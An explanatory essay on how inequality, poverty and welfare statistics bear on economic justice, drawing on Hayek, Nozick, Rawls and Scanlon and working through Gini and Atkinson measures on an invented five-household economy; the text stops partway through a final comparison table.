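# Measuring the Moral Quality of an Economy: Inequality, Poverty, Mobility and the Rate of Change of Welfare

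## What the numbers are meant to show

Economists, philosophers and statistical offices use numbers to judge how fairly an economy treats its people. The most familiar figures describe how unequally people share income and wealth, how many are poor, how often poor children rise above their parents' position, and how closely school results follow family income. People often cite these figures in moral arguments. When a statistical office reports that inequality has risen, for example, many readers conclude that the country has become less just.

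A statistic only describes an economy, so calling it unjust requires a further argument about what makes an economy unjust. Indicators also seldom move together, so anyone who wants a single verdict on an economy has to decide how to weigh them, or whether to weigh them at all. Political philosophy and welfare economics have both worked on these problems. Political philosophy supplies theories of what a just distribution would be, and welfare economics, which ranks social outcomes as better or worse, supplies most of the measures.

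### Income, wealth and consumption

Much confusion about inequality and poverty starts with what to count. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that develops statistical standards, set out the main concepts in a 2013 framework for household statistics. Income is the flow of resources a household receives over a period, including wages, self-employment earnings, returns on property, pensions and state benefits. Wealth is the value, at one moment, of the household's accumulated stock of housing, savings, pension rights and possessions. Net wealth is that value minus the household's debts. Consumption is the use of goods and services to meet needs and wants, and statisticians estimate it mainly from spending records.

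A household can rank high on one of these measures and low on another. A retired couple with a small pension and a valuable house has a low income but substantial wealth. A worker who loses a job for six months may live on savings and consume about as much as before, so the year's income understates how well the family lived. For this reason, some economists prefer consumption as a guide to living standards. They also prefer it because households with few resources tend to under-report their income but report their spending fairly accurately. However, the OECD notes that spending surveys miss the most among households at the top, so consumption data may make a society look more equal than it is.

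None of the three is the same as well-being, as the economist Amartya Sen has long argued. A person who needs a wheelchair, for example, must spend more than others to get around as easily, so two people with equal incomes may lead very unequal lives.

### Constituent, cause or symptom

Jim Manzi, writing in National Review, distinguished three reasons why a widening gap between a country's rich and poor might be a concern: the gap could be bad in itself, it could cause political trouble later, or it could be a symptom of some other problem. A change in any economic indicator can matter for these reasons, and an argument that is sound for one of them may fail for another.

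A *constituent* of injustice is a fact that, according to some theory, is itself part of what makes an economy unjust. Theories differ on which facts qualify, and data cannot settle the dispute. *What is wrong with inequality?* (Satz and White, 2021) describes several of these theories. Luck egalitarians hold that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through bad luck outside their control, so they consider an income gap that comes from being born into a poor family an injustice. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt held instead that what matters is whether each person has enough. On his view, poverty can be a constituent of injustice, but a gap between two people who both have enough cannot.

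In the role of *cause*, inequality matters because of its effects. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, in Cato Unbound's *What Should Egalitarians Want?* (2009), agreed that the pattern of incomes alone reveals little about whether a society is just. She objected to economic inequality because workers who cannot afford to quit must put up with arbitrary treatment, people who cannot keep up with rising standards of consumption suffer shame, and governments come to favour the better-off. Her follow-up essay, Cato Unbound's *How Does Inequality Matter* (2009), argues that someone worried about the political power of banks that are too big to fail should look at how concentrated the banking sector is. The Gini coefficient of income, the most common index of inequality, would not capture this power, because bank executives command far more money than they own.

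A *symptom* of injustice is a measurable fact that makes it more likely that an injustice exists, without being the injustice itself. Richardson, Schokkaert and colleagues, in *Social Progress... A Compass*, give the example of postcodes, which indicate social and economic advantage in some countries but are not themselves unjust. In Cato Unbound's *Economic Inequality and the Mirage of Injustice* (2009), Will Wilkinson treated income inequality as at most a symptom of injustice, and a poor one. Excluding ethnic minorities from good jobs can widen the distribution of income, but so can a new technology that makes skilled workers more productive.

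The role an indicator has makes a practical difference. If an income gap is a constituent of injustice, narrowing the gap removes some injustice directly. If it is a cause, narrowing it should help, but so might cutting the link between money and its effects, for instance by limiting what the rich can spend on election campaigns. Anderson did not object to such measures, but she thought it naive to assume they would always be enough. If the gap is only a symptom, changing the number may do no good. For example, a government could erase the differences between postcodes by redrawing postal boundaries, without making any poor family better off.

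One indicator can play several roles at once. Satz and White hold that inequality can be unfair because of its causes, such as discrimination, and also because of its effects, such as unequal status and power. They also point out that some inequalities between parents are themselves inequalities of opportunity between their children. Whether inequality is a constituent, a cause or a symptom therefore depends on the particular gap and the theory used to assess it.

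### Three principles for comparing distributions

People who agree on what to count still need a rule for deciding when one distribution is better than another. Welfare economists have built most of their measures from a few simple principles, three of which matter most.

The *Pareto principle* holds that a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off is an improvement. Few people reject it, but it seldom applies. Marc Fleurbaey observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* that most changes in public policy hurt some groups for the benefit of others, and the principle does not rank such changes. A tax that took one dollar from a billionaire and paid for a thousand vaccinations would not count as a Pareto improvement, because the billionaire would be a dollar poorer.

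*Anonymity* is the principle that it does not matter who holds which position. If Ann has 10 and Bob has 20, the distribution is as good as one in which Ann has 20 and Bob has 10. The principle is a form of impartiality, and adding it to the Pareto principle makes it possible to rank many more distributions. Suppose a reform changes the first distribution so that Ann has 21 and Bob has 10. The Pareto principle alone cannot rank the two situations, because Bob has lost. By anonymity, however, the new distribution is as good as one in which Ann has 10 and Bob has 21, which is a Pareto improvement on the original. The reform therefore counts as an improvement even though it halves Bob's income.

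Bob might reasonably complain, because anonymity ignores both where each person started and what each person needs. If Bob uses a wheelchair and Ann does not, swapping their incomes is not neutral. The principle is much more convincing when the numbers measure well-being, with differences in need already taken into account, than when they measure money.

The *Pigou-Dalton principle*, which goes back to work by the economists Arthur Pigou in 1912 and Hugh Dalton in 1920, holds that a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off person is an improvement if it does not reverse their positions. *Equity by the Numbers* (Adler 2013) sets out the conditions. One person must start with more of some valuable good than another, then lose some amount while the other gains exactly that amount. Afterwards the first must still have at least as much as the second, and nobody else's holding may have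 changed. A transfer of 20 that turns holdings of 100 and 20 into 80 and 40 meets all the conditions.

Some economists state the principle more broadly and allow the two people to change places, provided that the gap between them shrinks. Adler notes that the broad version follows from the narrow one once we add anonymity. Suppose someone with 10 gives 5 to someone with 4. The giver ends up with 5 and the receiver with 9, so their positions have reversed, but the gap has fallen from 6 to 4. By anonymity, this outcome is as good as one where the giver has 9 and the receiver has 5, which a transfer of just 1 would have produced without a reversal.

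Unlike the Pareto principle, Pigou-Dalton has principled opponents. It counts a transfer from a billionaire to a millionaire as an improvement, but anyone who holds Frankfurt's sufficiency view, that only having enough matters, will see no reason to care. Satz and White conclude that the two are incompatible. Pigou-Dalton also deals only with pure transfers, in which the total stays fixed, so it does not directly rank distributions with different totals, such as those of almost any economy at two dates thirty years apart.

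Adler nevertheless calls the principle the "linchpin of equity". There are, he argues, four main families of equity measure, and every one of them embodies Pigou-Dalton in some form:

- inequality measures, which cover the whole population;
- poverty measures, which ignore differences above a poverty line;
- social-gradient measures, which track gaps between groups such as races or classes;
- social welfare functions, which turn everyone's level of well-being into one ranking or number for society, at least when they give extra weight to the worse-off.

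On this account, the families of measures differ because they apply the principle to different goods, such as income, health or happiness, and because some restrict which transfers count. Suppose three people have incomes of 10, 60 and 100, and the poverty line is 25. If the richest gives 20 to the person in the middle, the incomes become 10, 80 and 80. Inequality falls on every standard measure, but no standard poverty measure changes, because the one poor person still has 10. A social-gradient measure registers the transfer only if the giver belongs to a higher-status group than the receiver.

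This is a helpful way to organise the field, but the measures have less in common than the word "linchpin" suggests. Adler concedes that the headcount ratio, the share of people below the poverty line, fails even the restricted versions of the principle. If a person just below the line gives money to someone destitute, the headcount does not change. Yet this ratio is the simplest poverty statistic and the one behind the official American rate. The utilitarian sum of everyone's well-being also fails the principle for well-being, because shifting a unit of well-being from one person to another leaves the sum unchanged. Pigou-Dalton is better understood as a requirement that many theorists place on a good measure of equity than as a property of all the measures in use.

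### The United States since about 1980

Adler opened his 2013 paper with a survey of American trends over roughly the previous thirty years and asked whether the country had become less equitable.

Inequality of annual income had risen since the 1970s under different definitions of income and different inequality measures, most steeply in measures that are sensitive to the very top. Wage and wealth inequality had risen as well. The evidence on consumption inequality was mixed. A number of studies found a much smaller increase than for income, but other researchers disputed their findings.

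Poverty followed no such trend. The official rate was 13% in 1980, 13.5% in 1990, 11.3% in 2000 and 15.1% in 2010, just after a severe recession. Bruce Meyer and James Sullivan found that poverty fell overall between 1980 and 2010 under some alternative definitions of income, and fell more when measured by consumption. The official rate has since fallen, and *Official Poverty Rate Declines Slightly and Income Inequality Remains High* (Harati, 2025) puts it at 10.6% for 2024.

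Some inequalities outside the economic sphere fell while income inequality rose. Sam Peltzman used the Gini coefficient to measure inequality in lifespan and found a dramatic long-run decline that continued through the 1980s and 1990s. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found that the spread of answers to survey questions about happiness narrowed sharply in the 1970s and kept narrowing in the 1980s, before widening slightly in the 1990s and 2000s. Trends in the gaps between black and white Americans were also mixed. Of fifteen health gaps that one research team followed from 1990 to 2005, eight narrowed, six widened and one did not change. The wage gap seems to have grown between 1980 and 2007, while the gap in reported happiness shrank considerably.

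These findings are compatible because they concern different things. Inequality of lifespan, for example, depends on how much age at death varies across the whole population, regardless of income. It can fall while the gap in life expectancy between rich and poor grows. So the fall that Peltzman found does not by itself answer the complaint that poor people die younger.

We also should not treat the improving indicators in the survey as cancelling out the worsening ones. Adler (2015) added a warning against this reading to the final version of *Equity by the Numbers*. He wrote that high income inequality distorts the democratic process and may well cause other inequities, and that it is also relevant in its own right. In the terms used above, he treats it as both a cause and a constituent of injustice. A fall in the inequality of happiness does not answer either objection to income inequality.

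### An economy of five households

Real economies differ in so many ways at once that it is hard to see what a measure contributes to a verdict, so we use an invented economy of five equal-sized households. We observe it twice, thirty years apart, and call the first snapshot Early and the second Late. The figures are annual incomes in thousands of dollars, adjusted for inflation. They are listed from the poorest household to the richest and don't identify which family holds which place.

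| | Poorest | Second | Third | Fourth | Richest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Late | 12 | 22 | 30 | 44 | 142 | 50 |

Average income rose by 25%. Whether the economy became better is a question on which the standard measures disagree.

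## Whether a distribution can be evidence of injustice

Some philosophers would deny that any list of incomes, Early or Late, can show that an economy is unjust. One argument is that market results cannot be just or unjust. Another is that justice depends on how people came by what they have, which a list of incomes does not record. Both arguments carry weight against inferring injustice directly from a statistic, but neither rules out that a statistic can be evidence of injustice. The philosopher behind the second argument came close to admitting this.

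### Only conduct can be just

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1979), in *Social Justice, Socialism & Democracy*, put his argument briefly in a lecture he gave in Sydney in 1976. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Only human conduct, and the rules that govern it, can be just or unjust.
2. In a market, no one intends or foresees what each person ends up with.
3. So what people end up with in a market is neither just nor unjust.

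In his words, "There can be no distributive justice where no one distributes."

The premise about markets rests on Hayek's account of prices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* (2012) repeats his example of tin, whose price rises when it becomes scarce, so that people use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. Incomes change in the same way. A tin miner may grow richer and a can maker poorer because of events that neither knew about and no one arranged.

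Hayek compared the market to a game of skill and chance in which everyone adds to a common pool and draws an uncertain share from it. In his view, cheating is unjust, but the losers cannot complain of injustice if everyone obeys the same rules. He did not think it mattered that players start with very different prospects, because the advantages parents pass on to their children are among the assets used in the game. He allowed for a decent minimum, provided outside the market, for people who do badly in it.

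The premise that only conduct can be just or unjust is plausible, but it supports less than Hayek wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry considers a child born with a cleft palate, which is bad for the child but involves no unjust act. The philosopher John Rawls agreed that such natural facts are neither just nor unjust, but added that institutions can deal with them justly or unjustly. Hayek could answer that repairing the palate is an improvement, not the correction of an injustice. But the entry argues that if one person accidentally destroys another's car, even Hayek would have to agree that the response can be just or unjust, although no one distributed the damage. A government's response to an outcome it knows about is also conduct, so it too can be just or unjust.

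The premise that no one foresees market outcomes is true of individuals but often false of groups. Nobody can say what a particular baker will earn next year, but a legislator can easily predict that barring married women from the civil service will lower women's earnings. A legislator who sees this and keeps the rule has decided to accept that effect. *Is Social Justice a Mirage?*, a chapter in a 2023 volume, accepts that a thorough critique of social justice must address the claim that injustice can result when the rules predictably favour some groups over others.

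Hayek went some way towards this position. He accepted that the deliberate design of political institutions raises a genuine question of justice. In the Sydney lecture he proposed judging rules of pay by whether they do as much as possible for the chances of any member of the community picked at random. He believed that a free market passes this test, but whether it does depends partly on how prospects are distributed, which statistics can help to show. He also said that extremely high incomes may sometimes be just, which is hard to reconcile with his view that market incomes are neither just nor unjust.

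Much of Hayek's hostility to social justice came from fear of what governments would do in its name. An authority that set out to pay everyone what they deserved would need enormous power over their lives. This is a serious argument against one remedy, but it does not show that a distribution cannot be unjust.

### Justice depends on how holdings arose

In *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), a defence of the minimal state, the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that whether a holding is just depends on how its owner came to have it. One principle covers how people come to own unowned things, another covers transfers such as gifts and sales, and a principle of rectification covers what people must do to repair theft, fraud and other breaches. On his theory, if every holding in a society satisfies these principles, the distribution is just, whatever its shape.

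Nozick's best-known argument concerns Wilt Chamberlain, a basketball star of the time. Readers pick whichever distribution they consider just, and Nozick calls it D1. Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from the price of every ticket to his team's home games. Over one season a million people come to watch, each dropping 25 cents into a box with his name on it. Chamberlain ends up with $250,000, more than anyone else has, and the economy has a new distribution, D2. The argument goes as follows:

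1. D1 is just, because the reader chose it.
2. The fans were free to spend their shares as they liked, and paying to watch basketball wrongs no one.
3. Whatever arises from a just distribution by just steps is itself just.
4. So D2 is just, although it no longer fits the pattern that the reader chose.

The immediate conclusion, as Horowitz (2012) puts it in *Justice*, is that D1 cannot be the only just distribution. Nozick drew a broader conclusion, that no government can maintain a pattern of distribution without continually interfering in people's lives.

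Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* has another example, which bears more directly on statistics. Three people could have any of these sets of incomes:

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 31 |
| Option 2 | 4 | 22 | 13 | 39 |
| Option 3 | 20 | 8 | 8 | 36 |

Someone who wants the largest total will pick Option 2, while someone who wants the most equal distribution, or the highest minimum, will pick Option 1. Suppose that in Option 2 A is B's slave and C is the overseer, that in Option 1 B and C still exploit A much as they would a slave, but only for one week a month, and that A is free only in Option 3. Anyone who follows one of these three rules then picks an option in which A is in some degree of bondage.

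The example shows that we cannot determine from incomes whether an arrangement is just, but incomes can still be evidence. A's income rises from 4 to 12 to 20 as A becomes freer. An observer who suspected that B and C were mistreating A would therefore have ranked the options correctly by tracking A's income instead of the overall spread. An anonymous measure such as the Gini coefficient cannot be used this way, because it ignores who has which income.

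Nozick's claim that just steps always preserve justice is also open to doubt. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s “Wilt Chamberlain” Argument for Libertarianism* (2024) describes the objection from power. Chamberlain can leave his fortune to his descendants, who may become oligarchs with control over other people's lives, and the resulting class divisions could last for centuries. No single payment of 25 cents causes this, and the children who grow up under the oligarchs never bought a ticket. Nozick argued that third parties have no complaint because their shares are unchanged, but they may lose influence and prospects even if they keep the same amount of money.

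1000-Word Philosophy also points out that people who care about equality need not demand it at every moment. They might want roughly equal wealth over whole lifetimes, which allows Chamberlain to be rich the day after the season ends. The philosopher David Schmidtz sees a major problem with what Nozick called time-slice principles, which judge a distribution at one moment without asking who holds what, but he thinks that not all patterned principles are of this kind. Most published figures on inequality and poverty are close to time slices because they cover a single year or date. Nozick's criticism therefore applies to anyone who treats such a figure as a constituent of injustice. It has much less force against someone who treats the figure as a symptom, because a distribution that is possible in a just economy can still be more common in unjust ones.

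### Justice in the background rules

Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* appeared in 1971, offered a reply to both arguments. He applied principles of justice to what he called the basic structure of society, which includes its constitution, property law, tax system, markets and schools, and the way they work together. People make and maintain these institutions, so judging them is compatible with Hayek's premise that justice concerns conduct and its rules. The institutions also set the terms on which people trade. Even if every trade is free of force and fraud, the conditions around it may be unfair, for example when a few families own all the land in a district and everyone else must rent from them. Rawls called the fairness of these conditions *background justice*. He thought that many separate, apparently fair deals could erode it over time, and that institutions therefore have to keep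 restoring it.

His first principle of justice guarantees everyone the same basic liberties, and it takes priority. His second principle sets two conditions on social and economic inequalities:

- They must attach to positions that are open to all under fair equality of opportunity, which means that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have similar prospects, whatever their family's class.
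- They must be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society. This is the *difference principle*, and economists call the corresponding formula maximin.

Suppose a society can choose among three sets of institutions, which would give its three social classes the following lifetime incomes, in invented units: 20, 20 and 20 under the first; 25, 40 and 90 under the second; and 23, 60 and 150 under the third. The difference principle requires the second, because everyone would get more than under strict equality and the least advantaged would get 25 instead of the 23 they would get under the richest option.

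Rawls presented the difference principle as an example of reciprocity between people who cooperate as equals. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, argues that this justification works only in a more personal form than Rawls accepted, one that considers whether particular individuals are better or worse off than they could have been. If so, tables that list incomes by rank omit information that matters to the principle's justification.

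In Rawls's reply to the Chamberlain example, D1 gives people a claim to whatever they earn under public rules that they know in advance include taxes, not a sum of money to use tax-free. On this view, a 70% tax on Chamberlain's $250,000 takes nothing that the system had promised him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Nozick suggests a rejoinder. Tastes and technologies change unpredictably, so a government that always aims at the best result for the worst-off will have to change its taxes unpredictably too, and will break some of its earlier promises. Rawls conceded that institutions always need adjusting. The rejoinder is a good reason to change tax rules slowly and with notice, but a weaker reason to reject Rawls's principle. Courts and legislatures also revise property and contract law when circumstances change, and few people think those revisions mean that nobody owns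 anything.

According to *History and Pattern* (2005), Nozick accepted Rawls's claim that the natural distribution of talent is morally arbitrary, but denied that it easily follows that the distribution is unjust. The difference principle does not depend on that conclusion, since it applies to what institutions do with talents, not to the talents themselves.

For someone who accepts Rawls's theory, the incomes in the five-household economy are some evidence about justice, but they don't settle whether the economy is just. The poorest household's income rose from 10 in Early to 12 in Late. This doesn't show that the difference principle is satisfied, because the principle compares the institutions a society could have, not two dates. If other workable rules would have brought the poorest household to 18, Late falls short. If no such rules could have brought it above 12, the richest household's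 rise from 100 to 142 does not violate the principle. Annual incomes are also only a rough guide to lifetime prospects, which were Rawls's concern. So on his theory the gap between rich and poor is at most a sign of injustice, and the injustice would be that the least advantaged have worse prospects than they need to.

### Nozick's rule of thumb

Nozick gave patterns a role at the end of his chapter on distributive justice, although his theory seems to leave none for them. The history of almost all existing property includes conquest, enslavement, plunder or fraud. His principle of rectification therefore applies nearly everywhere, and nobody has the records needed to apply it case by case.

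For this situation, Nozick suggested treating some patterned principles as rough approximations to what rectification would require. His example was close to Rawls's difference principle. A "rough rule of thumb" for repairing past injustice might be to organise society so that whichever group ends up worst off is as well off as possible. Besides the lack of historical information, the suggestion depends on two assumptions:

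1. Victims of injustice generally do worse than they otherwise would have done.
2. Members of the least well-off group are the most likely to be victims of the most serious injustices, or descendants of victims, to whom those who benefited owe compensation.

Nozick assumed that the people who benefited from injustice were the better-off, though he noted that the wrongdoers would sometimes be others in the worst-off group.

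Nozick wrote that this rule "may well be implausible" and that each society would have to ask which workable rule best fits its own history. He thought the issues too complex to settle without a full theory of rectification, which he never produced. He warned that introducing socialism "as the punishment for our sins" would go too far, but allowed that past injustices might be so great that a larger state would be necessary in the short run to repair them. He also concluded, though his admirers often overlook it, that until someone has worked out what rectification requires in a particular society, nobody can use his theory to condemn a scheme of transfer payments there, unless it is clear that no past injustice could justify the scheme.

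In this passage, Nozick treats a pattern of distribution as a symptom of injustice, even though his theory is purely historical. He sees nothing unjust in being at the bottom as such; it matters because people there are more likely than others to have unmet claims. His second assumption is about probabilities, and whether it is true depends on the country. It is plausible where a government seized a people's land and their descendants are still poor, but much less so where most of the poor are recent immigrants whose losses, if any, occurred elsewhere.

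Even where both assumptions hold, the rule matches payments to valid claims only roughly. Suppose that 60% of the worst-off group and 15% of everyone else have a valid claim. Payments to the worst-off group would then also go to the 40% of its members who have no claim, while claimants outside the group would receive nothing. Nozick could reply that doing nothing would leave every claim unpaid.

Other libertarians have resisted this idea. *Present Payments, Past Wrongs* challenges the common belief that Nozick's remarks could justify wholesale redistributive taxation. It emphasises buyers who had no reason to think they were buying stolen property, and argues that the duty to repair past wrongs is not comparable to the original duty to respect property. According to *Rectification and Historic Injustice*, libertarians typically also reject simple appeals to the claim that victims' descendants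 would be better off today if the injustice had not occurred. One well-known difficulty is that many of these descendants would never have been born without the injustice, because their ancestors would have met different partners. These objections concern who should pay and who can claim, and do not show that being poor is unrelated to having ancestors who were robbed.

### Six objections to inequality

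Other philosophers have tried to explain what is wrong with inequality by looking at how people treat one another. Scanlon (2018) asked why people should object to the difference between what they have and what others have, rather than simply want more. He found six reasons, some of which are easier to detect with statistics than others.

| Objection | What is wrong | Statistics that could help to detect it |
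|---|---|---|
| Unequal concern | An agency that owes a benefit to everyone gives some people less without good reason | Public spending and service quality by neighbourhood or group |
| Unequal status | People treat others as inferior | Surveys of attitudes, and experiments that send employers matched job applications |
| Control | The rich have unacceptable power over the lives of those with less | Ownership of firms, land and media, and the number of employers in a town |
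| Unequal opportunity | Selection for good positions is unfair, or some people never had the chance to qualify | Hiring rates for equally qualified people, and school results by family income |
| Unfair politics | Wealth distorts political institutions | Campaign donations, and how often laws match the wishes of each income group |
| Unfair mechanisms | No one can justify the institutions that produce the gap to those who have less | Partial evidence only, from comparing the incomes that different institutions produce |

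The Gini coefficient of income does not appear in the right-hand column. It detects none of the six wrongs directly, though it can give reason to suspect several of them, since large fortunes make control and political influence easier to buy.

Jonathan Wolff, in *Why Does Inequality Matter?*, a review of Scanlon's book, considers a government that paves the streets of the rich first. If it does so because it favours the rich, it fails to show equal concern for the poor. If it does so because of the ground beneath the streets, the poor have no complaint, unless every such decision happens to go the same way. If geology alone decided the order and favoured each neighbourhood half the time, the rich would come first in ten decisions out of ten only about once in a thousand times. So a long run of decisions favouring the rich can be strong evidence of bias even if each decision has an innocent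 explanation.

The objection to unfair mechanisms is the hardest to test with data. In Wolff's summary, Scanlon accepts an inequality only if it inevitably results from people using their liberty to live as they wish, or if it is in everyone's interest. This is a weaker demand than the difference principle, but Scanlon thinks it is enough to condemn the current level of inequality. Applying it requires knowing why top incomes rose and what would have happened under other rules, which a chart of top incomes doesn't show.

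Scanlon's approach is often called relational, as is Elizabeth Anderson's. On Anderson's view, equality is about how people stand to one another, not the pattern of holdings. It matters whether some must submit to others' arbitrary orders, whether some count as inferior, and whether all have a voice in common decisions. Two castes might have identical incomes while one of them may not enter the other's temples or marry into its families. In another society, a surgeon might earn four times as much as a bus driver but have no power over the driver and no higher standing. On a relational theory, then, an income gap can cause injustice or be a symptom of it, but is never unjust in itself.

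### How much a symptom should change our minds

Calling a gap between rich and poor a symptom of injustice is a claim about probability, which a simple calculation with invented figures can illustrate. Suppose that 30 of every 100 economies are unjust, and that a large gap appears in 80% of the unjust ones and 40% of the just ones.

| | Large gap | No large gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unjust | 24 | 6 | 30 |
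| Just | 28 | 42 | 70 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

Of the 52 economies with a large gap, 24 are unjust, so seeing a large gap should raise the probability of injustice from 30% to about 46%. The economy is still more likely to be just than unjust. Seeing no large gap should lower the probability to 12.5%, because only 6 of the 48 economies without one are unjust.

How far the probability moves depends on the ratio of how often the sign appears in unjust economies to how often it appears in just ones. Here the ratio is 80 to 40, or 2. Multiplying the initial odds of injustice, 30 to 70, by this ratio gives new odds of 60 to 70, which is again a probability of about 46%. If the gap appeared in 80% of both kinds of economy, the ratio would be 1 and seeing the gap should not change the probability, however shocking it looked. If it appeared in 80% of unjust economies and only 10% of just ones,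 the probability would rise to about 77%.

A good symptom therefore rarely has an innocent cause. Will Wilkinson objects that new technology can widen income inequality as easily as discrimination can, which would make the ratio for income inequality close to 1. One response is to choose a narrower indicator. A pay gap between men and women who do the same job with the same experience is harder to blame on technology than the overall spread of wages. But a comparison within each job will not show whether employers keep women out of the better jobs.

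The direction of a gap can matter as much as its size. Scanlon does not find it troubling that women generally live longer than men. He would be more concerned if men lived longer, because we might suspect that boys were getting better food and men better medical care. Even for a gap of the same size, we know of a likely innocent explanation in the first case and a likely unjust one in the second.

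Symptoms can also stop indicating how fair a country is once a government tries to improve them directly. If a government redraws postal boundaries to reduce the differences between postcodes, for example, smaller differences are no longer evidence that the country has become fairer.

The hardest question is where figures like 30, 80 and 40 could come from. Nobody can count the unjust economies without first deciding what makes an economy unjust, so people with different theories will fill in the table differently:

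- A strict egalitarian, who thinks that any large gap is unjust, will leave the cell for just economies with a large gap empty. For this person the gap is a constituent of injustice, and no inference is necessary.
- Someone who agrees with Frankfurt that only having enough matters will ask whether economies with large gaps also leave more people without enough. If they do not, the gap is no evidence at all.
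- A follower of Hayek will look for people who broke the rules or won special favours from government, and will learn more from the profits of firms with a legal monopoly than from the distribution of income.
- A follower of Nozick will expect large gaps in most just economies, since free exchange produces them. If they appear in 85% of economies with a clean history and 95% of the others, seeing one raises the probability from 30% only to about 32%.

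The starting figure of 30% also depends on the theory. Because so much property was once taken by force, a follower of Nozick should think it almost certain that any real economy contains unrepaired injustice. A national inequality figure then adds little, and it is more useful to ask which people have claims. Statistics on particular groups are more informative about this than statistics on the whole population.

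Some indicators are good evidence of injustice on several theories. Suppose that the descendants of enslaved people still own far less, generations later, than the descendants of the people who enslaved them. On Nozick's theory, this suggests that no one has repaired the original theft of labour. A follower of Rawls will suspect that the children of the poorer group do not have fair opportunities, and Anderson would ask whether others still treat that group as inferior. All three disagree about what injustice is, but each has a reason to take this gap more seriously than an equally large gap between groups with no such history.

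## Inequality of income and wealth

A gap between rich and poor cannot count as evidence of anything until someone measures it. This is fairly easy with two people, but with five it already involves choices that reasonable people dispute.

### Lorenz curves, the Gini coefficient and top shares

In 1905 the American economist Max Lorenz proposed a way of drawing a distribution that economists still use. Line up the households from poorest to richest, then work out what share of all income goes to the poorest fifth, to the poorest two-fifths together, and so on. The five-household economy gives these figures:

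| | Poorest 20% | Poorest 40% | Poorest 60% | Poorest 80% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal incomes | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Early | 5% | 15% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
| Late | 4.8% | 13.6% | 25.6% | 43.2% | 100% |

Plotting each row gives a *Lorenz curve*, which is a straight diagonal line when incomes are equal and sags below that line when they are unequal.

The *Gini coefficient*, which the Italian statistician Corrado Gini developed, is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the whole area under the diagonal. Comparing pairs of households gives the same number and is easier to do by hand. The Gini is the average income gap between two households drawn at random, where the same household can be drawn twice, divided by twice the mean income. In Early there are 25 possible draws, their gaps add up to 800, and the average gap is 32. Twice the mean is 80, so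 the Gini is 0.40. In Late the average gap is about 45 and twice the mean is 100, so the Gini is 0.45.

A *top share* is a simpler measure still: the fraction of all income that goes to some group at the top. The richest fifth received 50% of income in Early and 56.8% in Late. Economists usually look at a much smaller group, such as the top 1%, and rely on tax records because surveys miss many of the very rich. A top share ignores how the remaining income is divided among everyone else. If the fourth household gave half its income to the poorest, the top fifth's share would not change.

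All these measures rank Late as more unequal than Early, and so would any other standard index that satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle, because Late's Lorenz curve lies below Early's along its whole length. The comparison is less simple when two curves cross. A third economy, Rival, has the same total income as Early, distributed as 5, 25, 35, 45 and 90. Compared with Early, the poorest household has lost half its income to the second-poorest, and the richest has given 5 each to the third and fourth. Rival's poorest fifth gets 2.5% of income, against 5% in Early, but its poorest four-fifths get 55%, against 50%.

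Rival's Gini is 0.38, slightly lower than Early's. Anyone who cares mainly about destitution will find this odd, since the poorest household has just lost half of what it had.

### Atkinson's argument

Hugh Dalton began his 1920 article *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes* by observing that most people wanted less inequality but did not agree on how to measure it. He thought economists should measure it by its effect on economic welfare. Gini replied the next year that he and his Italian colleagues were measuring the inequality of incomes, not of welfare.

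The British economist Anthony Atkinson returned to the question in 1970. Aaberge, Bourguignon and colleagues (2017), in *Tony Atkinson and His Legacy*, explain that he shared Gini's interest in incomes but denied that anyone could measure their inequality without some idea of social welfare. His article includes a proof that helps show why. If two distributions have the same total and their Lorenz curves do not cross, Pigou-Dalton transfers alone can turn the lower curve into the upper one. Anyone who accepts the principle must therefore prefer the upper curve. When the curves cross, no such series of transfers exists. Getting from Early to Rival takes some transfers that reduce inequality and one that increases it, so ranking the two with an index requires weighting these against each other, and the data do not determine the weights.

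The Gini also gives each household's income a weight. For five households, the mean income times one minus the Gini equals a weighted sum of the incomes, with weights of 9/25 for the poorest household, then 7/25, 5/25, 3/25 and 1/25 for the richest. For Early, this is 40 × 0.60 = 24. An extra dollar for the poorest household therefore counts nine times as much as one for the richest. Because the weights depend only on rank, the poorest household's weight is 9/25 whether it has 10 or almost nothing, which is why the Gini responds so little to what happened in Rival.

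Someone might find these weights acceptable. Later work justified the Gini in terms of social welfare, and Aaberge and colleagues consider that justification as convincing as the one for Atkinson's own measures. They also credit Atkinson with showing that the Gini is most sensitive to transfers in the middle of a typical distribution. The Gini depends on rank, so a transfer of a given size changes it more when more people have incomes between those of the giver and the receiver. Two people whose incomes are a few thousand dollars apart have many others between them in the middle of the distribution and very few near the top.

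Atkinson preferred to put the value judgement where everyone could see it. He asked what income, if everyone had it, would give the same social welfare as the actual distribution. The answer is the *equivalent income*:

equivalent income = [(1/n) Σ y^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε))

Here n is the number of households, y is each household's income, and ε is inequality aversion. At ε = 0 the formula gives the ordinary mean. At ε = 1 it would require dividing by zero, so the geometric mean replaces it, which is the fifth root of the product of the five incomes. The weight of an extra dollar is proportional to y^(−ε). So at ε = 1 a dollar counts ten times as much for a household with an income of 10 as for one with an income of 100, and at ε = 2 it counts a hundred times as much.

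To find Early's equivalent income at ε = 2, we average 1/10, 1/20, 1/30, 1/40 and 1/100, which gives about 0.0437, and take the reciprocal, 22.9. *Atkinson's index* is one minus equivalent income divided by the mean, so it is 1 − 22.9/40, or 0.43. A person with this much aversion to inequality would accept losing 43% of total income if everyone shared the rest equally.

| | Early | Rival | Late |
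|---|---|---|---|
| Mean income | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Gini | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
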